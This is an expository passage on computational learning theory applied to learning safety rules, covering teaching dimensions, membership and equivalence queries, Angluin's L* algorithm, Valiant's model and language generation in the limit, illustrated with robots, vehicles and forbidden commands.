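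The difficulty remains even when the learner already knows some of the prohibitions. Suppose at most three of 10,000 commands are forbidden. If exactly three are, the teacher needs to show only those three, as negative examples. If only two are, the teacher has to show those two and all 9,998 permitted commands, because any command left out could be the third forbidden one.

### Learners that know someone is teaching them

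A learner could reason that a helpful teacher would have mentioned a third forbidden command. Recursive teaching makes this reasoning precise. The teacher and learner set aside the rules with the smallest teaching sets, then work out which of the remaining rules are now easiest to teach, and repeat until no rules remain. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any stage requires.

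*The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) analyzes the reverse of the forbidden-action class, in which at most one item is permitted. In the forbidden-action version, the teacher needs one negative example for each rule of the form "all except aₙ". Once these rules are set aside, only "all permitted" is left, so the learner can infer it without seeing any examples. This reduces the maximum number of examples needed from 10,000 to 1.

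In *Preference-based Teaching*, Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017) let the teacher and learner agree on an order of preference among the rules. The learner then picks the most preferred rule that fits the examples. If it always picks the smallest box that fits, two opposite corners are enough for any number of quantities, so ten quantities need 2 examples instead of 22.

Preference-based and recursive teaching need the same number of examples for finite classes, but the numbers can differ greatly for infinite ones. Suppose the vehicle's top speed can be any real number. No finite set of examples rules out every slightly higher limit, so recursive teaching has no easy rule to start with. A learner that prefers lower limits needs only one example, a run at top speed. Gao and colleagues also show that six labelled examples can teach a half-plane, such as the rule for the vehicle that tips over,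 or its counterpart in any number of dimensions.

*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) examines how few examples a teacher can use without colluding with the learner. It adopts Goldman and Mathias's criterion that once the examples have led the learner to the right rule, further correct examples must not make it switch to another. Two rules clash if each fits the examples used to teach the other, and a teaching scheme can meet the criterion exactly when no two rules clash.

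For example, suppose four galleries surround a courtyard, and a robot must learn which two adjacent galleries it may clean. Ordinary teaching takes two examples. In a non-clashing scheme, the teacher shows only the first of the two galleries in clockwise order. Gallery 1 fits both "1 and 2" and "4 and 1", but the teacher would have shown gallery 4 for "4 and 1", so the robot concludes that the rule is "1 and 2".

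### Teaching with positive examples only

Ordinary teaching needs a negative example to distinguish a rule from a larger rule that contains it. A preference-based learner can learn from positive examples alone, but Gao and colleagues prove that it must then prefer the smaller of any two nested rules. This preference is the subset principle, which here is an agreement between teacher and learner. The teacher's examples must also rule out every smaller rule contained in the one being taught, so they form a tell-tale set.

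That agreement doesn't shorten the lesson for "all permitted". Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove a lower bound for all non-clashing schemes that use only positive examples. If two rules differ in a single item, the lesson for the larger rule must include that item, because every lesson for the smaller rule also fits the larger one. "All permitted" has one more item than each of the N rules "all except aₙ", so its lesson still needs all N examples.

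Teaching a single prohibition from positive examples alone also takes many examples, whereas one negative example would be enough. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 commands is forbidden, and each possibility has its own lesson. Two lessons clash unless at least one of them includes, as a positive example, the command that the other forbids. There are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs of lessons and each positive example prevents only one clash, so some lesson needs at least 5,000 positive examples.

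| Rule | Learner accepts any rule that fits | Learner knows someone is teaching it | The same learner, positive examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| box with limits on d quantities | 2 positive, 2d negative | 2 positive | 2 positive |
| all except a₇ | 1 negative | 1 negative | about N/2 on average |
| all permitted | N positive | none | N positive |

### Teaching and VC dimension

VC dimension determines roughly how many random labelled examples a learner needs, and theorists have long wondered whether it also limits how many a teacher needs. It doesn't limit the ordinary teaching dimension, as the forbidden-action class shows. A class with a high VC dimension can also be easy to teach. If each rule permits one item that no other rule permits, the teacher needs to show only that item, however much the rules vary on other items.

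Recursive teaching is more closely connected to VC dimension. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (2017) proves that a finite class of VC dimension d has a recursive teaching dimension of at most about 39.4d². The same bound holds for non-clashing teaching, which never needs more examples than recursive teaching. Nobody knows whether the bound must be quadratic. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) shows that one natural way of looking for a better bound, greedily adding k examples at a time, can produce arbitrarily large teaching sets even when the VC dimension is at most 4k + 1.

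Non-clashing teaching may never need more examples than the VC dimension, d. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on Manfred Warmuth's class of ten rules over five items. Its VC dimension is 2 and its recursive teaching dimension is 3, but two examples are enough for non-clashing teaching.

*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) announced a proof for all finite classes, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that every such class has a set of d labelled items that fits exactly one rule. In Warmuth's class, every labelled pair fits at least two rules. The conjecture still holds for that class, so the class does not disprove it.

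Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, describe the general question as still open but settle it for one family. In that family, the rule to be taught is like one that lets a robot enter a particular room and the rooms directly connected to it, on a map where the connecting corridors never cross. Two labelled examples are always enough to teach which rooms are permitted, or four if all the examples must be positive.

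Some maps require four positive examples. Suppose a central room connects to four others arranged in a ring. The rule for the central room permits all five rooms, and the rule for each outer room forbids only the room opposite. To teach the central room's rule, the teacher has to show all four outer rooms, just as teaching the "all permitted" rule requires showing every action.

### Choosing informative demonstrations

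In robotics, teachers usually teach by demonstration. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, studied a learner that infers what the demonstrator values by assuming that each chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives. In one task, crossing dark ground uses ten times as much battery power as crossing light ground. The learner finds out most from a demonstration that starts where a detour over light ground is only just worth taking, and little from one that starts where the shortest route also uses the least power.

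The algorithm repeatedly picks the demonstration that eliminates the largest share of the possible values. With randomly chosen starting points, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on two navigation tasks and 8 times as many on two others.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) found that this algorithm often stops too early. If it demonstrates two equally good actions from the same place, the learner can infer that their values are exactly equal. The remaining possibilities then form a flat slice with no volume, so the algorithm's measure of uncertainty falls to zero even though there are still many of them.

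Brown and Niekum instead list the comparisons a learner needs to behave correctly, then greedily choose demonstrations that cover them all. This is the set cover problem again. On 20 random grids, their method took about a second per grid and chose about 17 single-step demonstrations on average, after which the learner picked a wrong action in 0.7% of positions. The earlier method took between nine minutes and almost three hours per grid, chose 5 to 8 demonstrations, and left the learner wrong in 19% to 31% of positions. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) uses the same greedy approach for a learner that copies actions directly.

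Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes its demonstrations come from a teacher. It looks for values that would make the demonstrations both sensible and informative. In a simulated ball-sorting task with well-chosen demonstrations, it learned faster than a standard learner.

### When the demonstrator is not teaching

People often choose poor demonstrations even when they are trying to teach. Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people online, asked them to choose the most informative paths for a robot, and offered a $4 prize for the best teaching. Only 5 of the 40 who received no further advice chose an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 17 of the 40 who also read an explanation of what makes a path informative. People who are just doing a job have even less reason to choose informative examples, and Brown and Niekum cite an experiment in which people demonstrated a task differently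 when teaching it than when just doing it.

Even a skilled teacher may misjudge the learner. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) points out that models of this kind assume the teacher and learner share the same preferences among rules. For example, two corners teach the box only if the learner chooses the smallest box that contains them.

The harm from mistaking ordinary work for teaching depends on what the learner infers from it. A learner that infers a box and mistakes the most extreme runs for its corners is too cautious until later runs widen the box. The courtyard robot can make a worse mistake. If a cleaner who may enter galleries 4 and 1 happens to start in gallery 1, the robot concludes that it may clean galleries 1 and 2, and enters gallery 2, which is forbidden.

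The software agent is at the greatest risk of error. After watching staff work for a month, it has seen no negative examples, because the staff never run forbidden commands. If it assumes the staff were teaching it, it concludes that nothing is forbidden, including the command that wipes the disk. This is a mistake because the absence of a warning is evidence of safety only if someone has undertaken to give all the warnings, which the staff have not done. An agent that didn't assume it was being taught would still doubt every command it hadn't seen.

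Brown and Niekum's learner has a setting for how strongly it assumes that demonstrations are informative. When the setting is zero, the learner behaves like a standard one. Engineers who don't know how the demonstrations were made can keep the setting low.

If engineers know of a danger, they should label it. They can tell an agent that a command is forbidden without running the command themselves, and that one label may replace thousands of safe demonstrations. But suppose they have labelled two of 10,000 commands as forbidden and suspect that there is a third. The agent can treat their list as complete, which requires no more checking but is safe only if the engineers already know the whole rule. Otherwise, someone has to check the other 9,998 commands.

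## Asking questions and receiving counterexamples

A learner can ask about the cases it is unsure of instead of relying on a teacher to choose examples. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) compared several kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the rule permits a particular item. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole rule and asks whether that rule is correct. If it isn't, the learner receives a counterexample, an item that the proposed rule gets wrong. The museum robot could ask "May I polish?" or "Is the rule 'full care'?" If the rule is "daily care", the answer to the second question is "No, you may not polish."

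Membership queries work well for boxes. Suppose the warehouse vehicle has 1,024 possible speeds and 1,024 possible loads, and the learner has seen one safe run. To find the highest permitted load, it asks about a load halfway between the safe one and the maximum. If the answer is yes, the limit is at least that high; otherwise it is lower. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions are enough for one limit and about 40 for all four, although the grid has more than a million settings.

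Equivalence queries can be just as efficient if the learner may propose any set, even one that isn't a box. The learner proposes the set of items that more than half of the remaining rules permit. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of those rules. The grid contains about 275 billion boxes, so 38 proposals are enough.

But to find a counterexample, a person would have to compare everything the proposed rule permits with everything the true rule permits. Angluin doubts that experts can do this reliably and suggests testing each proposal on random labelled items instead. To have at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a rule that is wrong on more than 5% of such items, the learner can test its first proposal on 72 items, its second on 86, and so on. These tests can easily miss rare dangers. If a proposal's only mistake is to permit a dangerous command that makes up one request in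 10,000, it has a 99% chance of passing on all 72 items.

### Angluin's algorithm for sequences of actions

Some safety rules depend on the order of actions. Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns such rules if a finite automaton can represent them. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. Each action moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one, and it accepts a sequence of actions if it ends in an accepting state.

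Suppose a display case has a button that opens it when it is closed and closes it when it is open. The robot can press the button or dust, and a session is permitted if it leaves the case closed. The learner knows nothing about the case and can only ask about sessions. A later version of L*, from the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, works as follows:

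1. The learner asks about the empty session, and the answer is yes.
2. It asks about dusting once (yes) and pressing once (no). Pressing must therefore lead to a second state, while dusting seems to change nothing.
3. It asks about pressing and then dusting (no), and about pressing twice (yes). Dusting again seems to change nothing, and a second press seems to lead back to the first state.
4. It proposes an automaton with two states, in which only pressing switches between them. The answer to this equivalence query is yes.

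Here, the learner found the whole automaton with five membership queries, and the equivalence query only confirmed it. The learner still needed that confirmation because, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, infinitely many automata fit any finite set of answers. For example, the five answers don't rule out a button that jams after a hundred presses.

Counterexamples contribute more when each action is harmless by itself. Suppose the robot may use ammonia and bleach, but never bleach immediately after ammonia. The empty session, ammonia alone and bleach alone are permitted, so the learner has no evidence of a second state and proposes that every session is permitted. It then receives the counterexample "ammonia, bleach".

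The proposed automaton treats the situation after ammonia as identical to the start. But bleach is permitted at the start and forbidden after ammonia, so these must be different states. The learner now asks about each session both as it stands and with bleach added, and finds a third state:

| Session so far | Permitted if it ends here? | Permitted if bleach comes next? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | yes |
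| ammonia | yes | no |
| ammonia, bleach | no | no |

The learner proposes the correct automaton after ten membership queries in all. If a counterexample is long, binary search finds the step where the old automaton went wrong. This search takes about ten queries for a session of 1,000 actions.

L* needs at most m equivalence queries and about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n membership queries, where m is the number of states in the smallest correct automaton, k is the number of possible actions, and n is the number of actions in the longest counterexample. The learner could eventually succeed with equivalence queries alone by proposing every automaton in turn, but this could take far too long.

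Without counterexamples, the learner may need many more queries. Angluin considers rules that each permit a single sequence of n binary choices, like a password. If the learner is told only that a proposal is wrong, it may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, even if it can also ask membership queries. For 20 choices, that is more than a million.

### Valiant's original model

Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) is famous for introducing PAC learning, but Hanneke and colleagues point out that it describes a different model. Valiant's learner receives random examples that are all positive, and it can also make membership queries. Unlike a PAC learner, it must never permit a forbidden item. With high probability, it may miss only a small share of the permitted items that arrive.

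Valiant suggests that a human expert, a database of past observations or a deduction system could answer the learner's questions. The learner also needs examples. If the rule permits only one item, a learner without examples may have to ask about almost every item before finding it. The learner of boxes has the same problem if it doesn't start from a safe run.

One class Valiant studied consists of rules with several sets of conditions, where meeting any one set is enough for permission. Suppose the museum robot may enter a gallery if the gallery is closed to visitors, or if a guard is present and the alarm is off. The learner knows that meeting an extra condition never makes entry forbidden.

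The learner first sees the robot enter a closed gallery with a guard present, the alarm off and the lights on. It then removes one condition at a time and asks whether entry would still be permitted. Entry is still permitted without the guard, and then with the alarm on too. It is not permitted once the gallery is also open, so the learner restores the closed gallery. Entry is permitted with the lights off, so a closed gallery is enough on its own.

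Later, the learner sees the robot enter an open gallery and uses three more questions to find the combination of guard and alarm. Each example that gets a "no" is a near miss that the learner constructed itself. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) calls this procedure "walking down the hypercube". It adds that efficient learners that use membership and equivalence queries can be turned into PAC learners with membership queries because, as Angluin explained, random labelled examples can replace the equivalence queries.

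### Certifying examples with a few questions

In 2026, Hanneke and colleagues worked out which classes are learnable in Valiant's model without his requirements that the learner run in polynomial time and output a rule from the class. Their criterion uses an adaptive series of questions, in which each question may depend on earlier answers, to certify positive examples. The series certifies a set of examples if every rule that fits the answers permits all of them. When the items are strings of d bits, a class is learnable exactly when every possible set of positive examples can be certified by a series whose length is at most polynomial in d.

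For boxes, two questions are enough to certify any number of safe runs. The learner asks about two opposite corners of the smallest box around the runs, and both answers must be yes.

After certifying its examples, the learner permits only the closure given the answers, which contains nothing forbidden. The closure also covers most new permitted items, because a learner that asks q questions about strings of d bits has at most 2^((d+1)(q+1)) possible outputs. With the number of outputs limited in this way, one that covers a large random sample probably covers most of what arrives later.

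If q questions are enough to certify any set of positive examples, the learner needs at most q(d/ε) log(1/δ) examples and questions, up to logarithmic factors. Conversely, if a learner needs m examples and questions to reduce both ε and δ to 1/20, then a number of questions proportional to m²d² is enough to certify any set of positive examples.

The model lies strictly between learning from positive examples alone and PAC learning. For example, suppose an agent has 1,024 numbered commands, each with a test version. One ordinary command, number i, is forbidden, and so are all the test versions numbered below i. Positive examples alone are not enough as such lists grow, for the same reason as in the one-forbidden-action class. But the learner can find i by binary search, using ten questions about the test versions. Hanneke and colleagues note that membership queries usually make learning more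 efficient but rarely change which classes are learnable, although they do in this model.

### Half-planes and the forbidden action

The same change happens for half-planes, such as the rule for a vehicle that tips over when it is both fast and heavy. No number of safe runs is enough to learn this class for every distribution, but Hanneke and colleagues show that three well-chosen questions can certify any number of runs:

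1. The learner draws the smallest polygon around the recorded runs.
2. At one corner of the polygon, it extends the two edges that meet there to form a wedge. It closes the wedge with a third line, so that the resulting triangle contains the whole polygon.
3. It asks about the triangle's three corners. If all three are permitted, so is everything between them, because a half-plane that contains three points contains the whole triangle.
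4. If any of the three is forbidden, the learner tries another corner of the polygon.

At least one corner of the polygon works. If the line separating safe from unsafe settings slides towards the polygon without turning, it first touches the polygon at a corner. The wedge there opens away from the line, so the learner can choose a triangle that lies entirely on the safe side. The learner outputs the triangle that passes the test. Because triangles have a small VC dimension, a triangle that covers enough runs will probably cover most later ones.

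When the limits depend on d quantities instead of two, the method needs a number of positive examples proportional to (d² log d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε and a number of questions proportional to d³ log³ d · log(1/(εδ)). Any learner needs a number of examples or questions at least proportional to d. Nobody knows the smallest possible numbers, or whether an algorithm can learn in polynomial time in this setting.

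The method also requires asking about intermediate settings. If the vehicle has only on-off switches, a half-space can forbid any single combination of switches while permitting all the others. Learning such a rule is the same as the one-forbidden-action problem, so the class becomes unlearnable.

That problem remains unsolvable in Valiant's model when the list of actions is infinite, even though the VC dimension is only 1. Suppose the learner may use 1,000 examples and 1,000 questions. Someone secretly picks one of a million actions to forbid, and the examples are drawn uniformly at random from the rest. The questions will almost certainly miss the forbidden action, so every answer will be yes.

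The learner must then guess which actions to leave out. If it may leave out only 5% of the permitted actions, its chance of succeeding is at most about 5.1%. Even if the learner can ask more questions, they are not enough when the list of actions is long enough.

A single equivalence query would be enough. The learner proposes "all permitted", and if that is wrong, the counterexample is the forbidden action.

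### Counterexamples to rules that are too broad

A learner that keeps receiving positive examples doesn't need counterexamples to rules that are too narrow. *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007) surveys learners that receive a text of positive examples. Whenever a learner's current guess permits forbidden items, the learner also receives one of them.

Such a learner can go through a numbered list of rules, much as it would with an informant. It drops a rule when a positive example falls outside the rule or a counterexample shows that the rule is too broad. For example, if the museum robot starts with "anything goes" and the curator's rule is "daily care", the robot might be told that it may not polish, and it would then try the next rule. It needs at most one counterexample for each rule it drops.

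Counterexamples remove Gold's obstacle for every class whose rules a program can list and check. For boxes together with "no limits", one counterexample is enough, just as one negative label was. *Iterative Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* (Jain and Kinber, 2006) proves that even a learner that remembers only its current guess can identify every such class, if it can guess rules outside the class.

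Jain and Kinber (2008) report in *Language Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* that a learner with unlimited memory can identify the same classes whether it receives a counterexample or is only told that its guess is too broad. Receiving the counterexample late does not reduce what it can learn either.

A learner with limited memory can fail when counterexamples are delayed. Suppose the true rule is either a finite set or the rule that permits everything. While the learner guesses "everything", every new positive example fits, and the learner must eventually stop recording them for its guess to settle. When a counterexample finally arrives, the learner may no longer know which items it saw.

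Negative examples chosen without regard to the learner's guesses can be much less useful. Jain and Kinber report that a fixed number of arbitrary negative examples doesn't let a learner identify any additional class of rules, as long as every rule forbids at least that many items. For example, telling the vehicle ten times not to drive off the loading dock doesn't help if every candidate rule already forbids it.

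The learner receives a counterexample only after guessing a rule that is too broad. Such a guess is harmless if an engineer reviews it before the robot acts on it. Otherwise, the robot may cause an accident, and that accident is the counterexample.

### Asking instead of trying

Suppose loads range from 1 to 1,024 kilograms and the vehicle can safely carry up to 300. After a safe run with 1 kilogram, a learner using binary search will first ask about 512 kilograms. An engineer can answer this from a desk, but a real trial would tip the vehicle over.

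If the learner can get answers only through trials, it can raise the load one kilogram at a time, which causes at most one accident but may take 1,023 trials. If two accidents are acceptable, 45 trials are enough. The learner raises the load by 45 kilograms, then by 44, then by 43, and so on, and after the first accident it goes up one kilogram at a time from the last safe load. Binary search needs only ten trials but may cause ten accidents. A simulator allows the learner to use binary search without any real accidents, but its answers may be wrong if its model of the vehicle is inaccurate.

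People also give wrong answers. Angluin expects errors in any practical use of queries, some random and others due to consistent ignorance or bias. A single error can make the learned rule badly wrong. If the engineer mistakenly says that 512 kilograms is safe, the learner asks only about higher loads, gets the answer "no" every time, and sets the limit at 512.

If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all 40 answers for the box are right only about 13% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 95%, but requires 200 questions in total. Repetition doesn't help if the engineer has a mistaken belief or the simulator has a faulty model. Recordings of safe runs can expose only a wrong "no", although a wrong "yes" is more dangerous.

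Some questions are also unnatural. In Angluin's example, a system learning to recognize tumours would have to produce artificial X-rays showing exactly the features in question. She suggests that questions about general descriptions may be more reasonable. An engineer, for example, may find it easier to say whether any load above 500 kilograms is safe than to judge hundreds of odd combinations of speed and load. These remarks are practical judgments, not experimental results.

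The human time required depends heavily on the class. At one question a minute, finding the box takes 40 minutes, while asking about each of 10,000 commands takes 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

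## Generating valid outputs without identifying the rule

Asking about all 10,000 commands takes weeks, but an agent may only need to find some permitted commands to use.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan turned this into a formal problem in 2024. As in Gold's game, someone picks a rule from a list the learner knows and shows the learner the permitted items in any order. After each example, the learner outputs one item instead of guessing the rule, and nobody tells it whether the output is right. The learner generates in the limit if, from some step onwards, every output is a permitted item that it hasn't yet seen.

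Every rule must allow infinitely many items, or the learner could run out of new ones. Requiring new items also makes the problem hard, because a learner that could repeat its examples would never make a mistake.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for every countable list of infinite rules, one algorithm can generate valid outputs from positive examples alone without identifying the rule. Besides the examples, the algorithm only needs a way to check whether a given rule on the list permits a given item. The theorem covers many classes that no learner can identify from such examples.

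One such class consists of all evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, positive or negative. Some have a first number and run upwards for ever, while others run for ever in both directions. A learner can't identify the class, because a sequence with no first number always looks like one that starts at the lowest number seen so far. But after seeing 3 and 7, the learner can safely output 11, 15, 19 and so on, which are in the closure because every sequence that contains 3 and 7 also contains them.

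The closure isn't enough if each rule may also permit any finite number of stray numbers, because 3 and 7 might both be strays, and the closure then contains only the examples. The learner can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers it has seen and adding their difference to the larger one. Once all the strays have appeared, the two largest numbers will eventually both belong to the sequence, and from then on every output will too, although the learner can't tell when it has reached that point.

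### Critical rules

A learner that always outputs items from the first listed rule that fits the examples may get stuck on a rule that is too broad. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by using what they call critical rules. A rule is critical if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier rule that also fits. At step t, the learner looks at the first t rules, finds the last critical one and outputs an unseen item from it.

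Let h₁₀ be the true rule.

1. As in the proof of Angluin's theorem, the examples eventually refute every earlier rule that forbids something h₁₀ permits. The earlier rules that survive all contain h₁₀, so h₁₀ is critical from then on.
2. Any later critical rule lies inside h₁₀, because h₁₀ comes before it and fits.
3. Once the learner has reached step 10 and h₁₀ is critical, the last critical rule is either h₁₀ or a rule inside it. Everything the learner outputs is therefore permitted.

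Overgeneralization no longer makes the learner fail. If a rule that is too broad comes before h₁₀, the learner passes over it in favour of h₁₀ or a narrower rule. If it comes after h₁₀, it isn't critical. The learner may use a rule that is too narrow. That would be a failure in Gold's game, but here any item from that rule is still permitted.

For example, suppose the list consists of the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, the true rule is the multiples of 6, and the first twelve examples are 12, 24, 36, … 144. If the learner always picks the smallest unseen number, it outputs 1 at the first step and 2 at each of the next ten, and neither is a multiple of 6. At step 12, the multiples of 12 become the last critical rule, and the learner outputs 156. Its outputs are valid from this step on, even though it still has the wrong rule here.

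A program can't compare two infinite rules on every item, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program compares them on only the first m items and increases m until it finds an item to output. This is enough because the output is always one of the items it has compared. Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, a library of computer-checked results on generation, report that the core of the theorem takes only about 330 lines to formalize.

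### Avoiding one forbidden action without finding it

In the one-forbidden-action class, a learner can succeed by outputting an unseen action numbered above t at each step t. If a₁₀₀₀ is forbidden, the learner's outputs are all valid from step 1,000 onwards, but it never determines which action is forbidden or when its outputs became reliably valid. No learner can identify this class from a text, or learn it approximately from positive examples.

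Another strategy is never to output the same action twice. At most one action is forbidden, so the learner makes at most one mistake, but that mistake can come at any time and may wipe the disk.

Both strategies require an endless supply of other actions. An agent with 10,000 commands would eventually run out of new ones to try, and the forbidden command might be the last one left.

The learner is also free to choose any permitted action, whereas a machine usually has to carry out a request. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to learners that must complete a prompt, which is the beginning of a string. They assume that every rule on the list permits arbitrarily long completions of every prompt. If only a₇ would satisfy a request, the learner has to decide whether a₇ is forbidden.

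### Uniform generation and the closure dimension

Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, distinguish three guarantees by what the necessary number of examples may depend on:

- In generation in the limit, it may depend on both the true rule and the order of the examples.
- In non-uniform generation, it may depend on the rule but not on the order.
- In uniform generation, one number works for every rule and every order.

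The second and third guarantees count only distinct examples, since an adversary could otherwise repeat one example for ever.

Every countable class of infinite rules allows non-uniform generation. In the one-forbidden-action class, for example, if a₁₀₀₀ is forbidden, any 1,000 distinct examples are enough, in any order. But according to Li and colleagues, Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju showed that a program can't always generate non-uniformly if it can only check whether a given rule permits a given item.

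Uniform generation is possible exactly when the closure dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of distinct examples that fit some rule in the class and have a finite closure. If it is d, any d + 1 distinct examples have an infinite closure, and the learner can keep outputting new items from that closure without a mistake. If the dimension is infinite, an adversary can show arbitrarily many examples whose closure contains nothing else. Every new item is then excluded by some rule that fits the examples, so no fixed number of examples guarantees that the learner will avoid mistakes.

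For example, if an agent has two possible rules that share exactly 20 commands, the closure dimension is 20. After 20 examples the agent may still have to guess, but the 21st example shows which rule is true. In the one-forbidden-action class, the closure is always just the examples, so the closure dimension is infinite.

Boxes are much easier. If the warehouse vehicle's speed and load can take any fractional value, two different safe runs are enough to generate new safe settings, because every box that contains both runs also contains the infinitely many settings between them. Two runs are still enough if the class also includes the rule "no limits", although no learner can then identify the class.

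Every finite class of infinite rules has a finite closure dimension, because finitely many rules have only finitely many intersections. A fixed number of examples is therefore enough to generate valid outputs, but it may not be enough to identify the rule, even when there are only two. Suppose one rule allows any command and the other allows only even-numbered commands. An agent that has seen only even-numbered examples cannot tell which rule is true, but it can safely use even-numbered commands from the start.

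The closure dimension also differs from the VC dimension. If engineers know that infinitely many commands are safe and know nothing about infinitely many others, the VC dimension is infinite but the closure dimension is zero. In the one-forbidden-action class, the VC dimension is finite and the closure dimension is infinite.

### Validity against breadth

A learner can generate in the limit while producing only a narrow range of outputs. The learner that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe begins with rules that are too broad and may then keep moving to narrower ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early outputs to the hallucinations of language models and its later outputs to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output.

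Kalavasis and colleagues study learners that have a set of possible outputs at each stage. They require this set to eventually contain all the unseen permitted items and nothing else. They prove that, for most classes, a broad family of language models cannot meet this requirement, including models that predict the next token.

For the one-forbidden-action class, requiring full coverage brings back the difficulty of identification. If the learner's range contained exactly the unseen permitted actions, any action missing from both the range and the examples would be forbidden. Anyone who could determine the range could then identify the rule. No learner can do that from a text, but negative examples remove this obstacle.

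A learner can cover part of the set of permitted items. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) put the permitted items in a fixed order and consider what share of the first n the learner ever outputs. The lower density is the limit inferior of this share, roughly the lowest level it keeps returning to as n grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm has a lower density of zero in some cases. In earlier work, Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm with a lower density of at least one half for every countable class.

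No learner can guarantee that it will output more than half of the valid items, even if it knows the rule. Its outputs must be new, and an adversary that always shows the first item neither of them has used can get to about half of the items first.

An average over the whole list can hide large gaps. Suppose a learner outputs every whole number except a stretch after each power of two, such as 1,024 to 1,034, and these stretches slowly grow without limit. Its density is still 1. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure coverage within every long stretch. They prove that for some classes, any learner that eventually outputs only permitted items must leave arbitrarily long stretches almost empty. When each item is described by two or more quantities, such as speed and load, coverage is measured within rectangles instead of stretches. It can then be zero even if the learner knows the rule.

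A robot could therefore keep finding new permitted tasks while neglecting a whole area of its work.

### How many examples simple grammars require

Even for a finite class, the number of examples that guarantees success may be impossible to calculate. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* that no program can calculate a sufficient number for every pair of context-free grammars with infinite languages. These grammars can describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets.

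The proof turns any computer program into two grammars. If the program stops after t steps, the strings that both grammars permit are complete records of its run. One grammar checks the odd-numbered steps and the other checks the even-numbered ones. Each step ends with one of two separators, so there are 2ᵗ such strings. The learner may see all of them and still not know which grammar is the true one. A number of examples known to be sufficient would therefore put a limit on t, and running the program up to that limit would show whether it ever stops, which no method can determine for every program.

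For rules that finite automata can represent, the number of examples needed is computable but can be enormous. For three rules over two symbols, each with an automaton of at most 10 states, the upper bound is 2 to the power 10³, a number with 302 digits. Arenas and colleagues construct families of rules for which the number needed grows almost as fast as this bound. Some finite families of pattern languages also need exponentially many examples, even though pattern languages are identifiable from a text.

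*On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies automata that can never return to a state after leaving it. For three rules of the same size, the paper's bound is 2²⁸, or about 268 million examples. Each wrong example in the data adds at most three to the bound. If the learner may ask whether one string of its choice is permitted, the bound falls to 2¹⁹, or 524,288. For context-free grammars, the number of examples needed is uncomputable even if the learner can ask such questions.

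### Counting mistakes

A learner can make its last mistake very late and still make few mistakes. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives the example of two rules that share n items. The learner outputs shared items until none are left, then has to guess, so it makes at most one mistake. For the two grammars built from a program, a learner can in principle also make at most one mistake, but nobody can calculate in general how late it may come.

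For N rules, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that log₂ N mistakes are enough, rounded down. Their learner gives every rule a weight of 1 and works as follows:

1. It outputs the unseen item with the greatest total weight of rules that permit it.
2. When the next example arrives, it drops every rule that forbids the example.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that forbids its last output.

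Each mistake doubles the true rule's weight. The learner's output had at least as much weight behind it as the example did, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds, and the total weight never rises. The total starts at N, so the true rule's weight can double at most log₂ N times. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most ten mistakes. It also makes its last mistake as early as any learner can guarantee.

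In an infinite class, these two goals can conflict. Li and Zhang work out the exact trade-off for deterministic learners on a "staircase" of rules. Rule 1 permits the first block of items, rule 2 permits the first two blocks, and so on. Each rule also permits infinitely many items that no other rule permits. Once the examples have covered exactly the first k blocks, the learner has two sensible choices. It can output an item unique to rule k, which is correct only if rule k is true, or an item from block k + 1, which is correct if any later rule is true.

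Suppose the blocks contain 10, 100, 1,000 items and so on, and rule 3 is true. A learner that always chooses the private supply makes up to two mistakes, but is safe after 111 distinct examples. A learner that always chooses the next block makes at most one mistake, but may not be safe until it has seen 1,111 distinct examples. If rule 10 is true, the first learner may make nine mistakes, while the second still makes at most one.

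### Guarantees for a fixed number of steps

*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) shows that generation in the limit may not help when a machine will run for only 1,000 steps. Suppose any finite number of actions may be forbidden. A learner that outputs an unseen action numbered above t at each step t will eventually output only allowed actions. But for any learner and any number of steps, there are examples and a rule that fits them under which every output so far was forbidden. A learner can therefore satisfy the definition and still make a mistake at each of the 1,000 steps.

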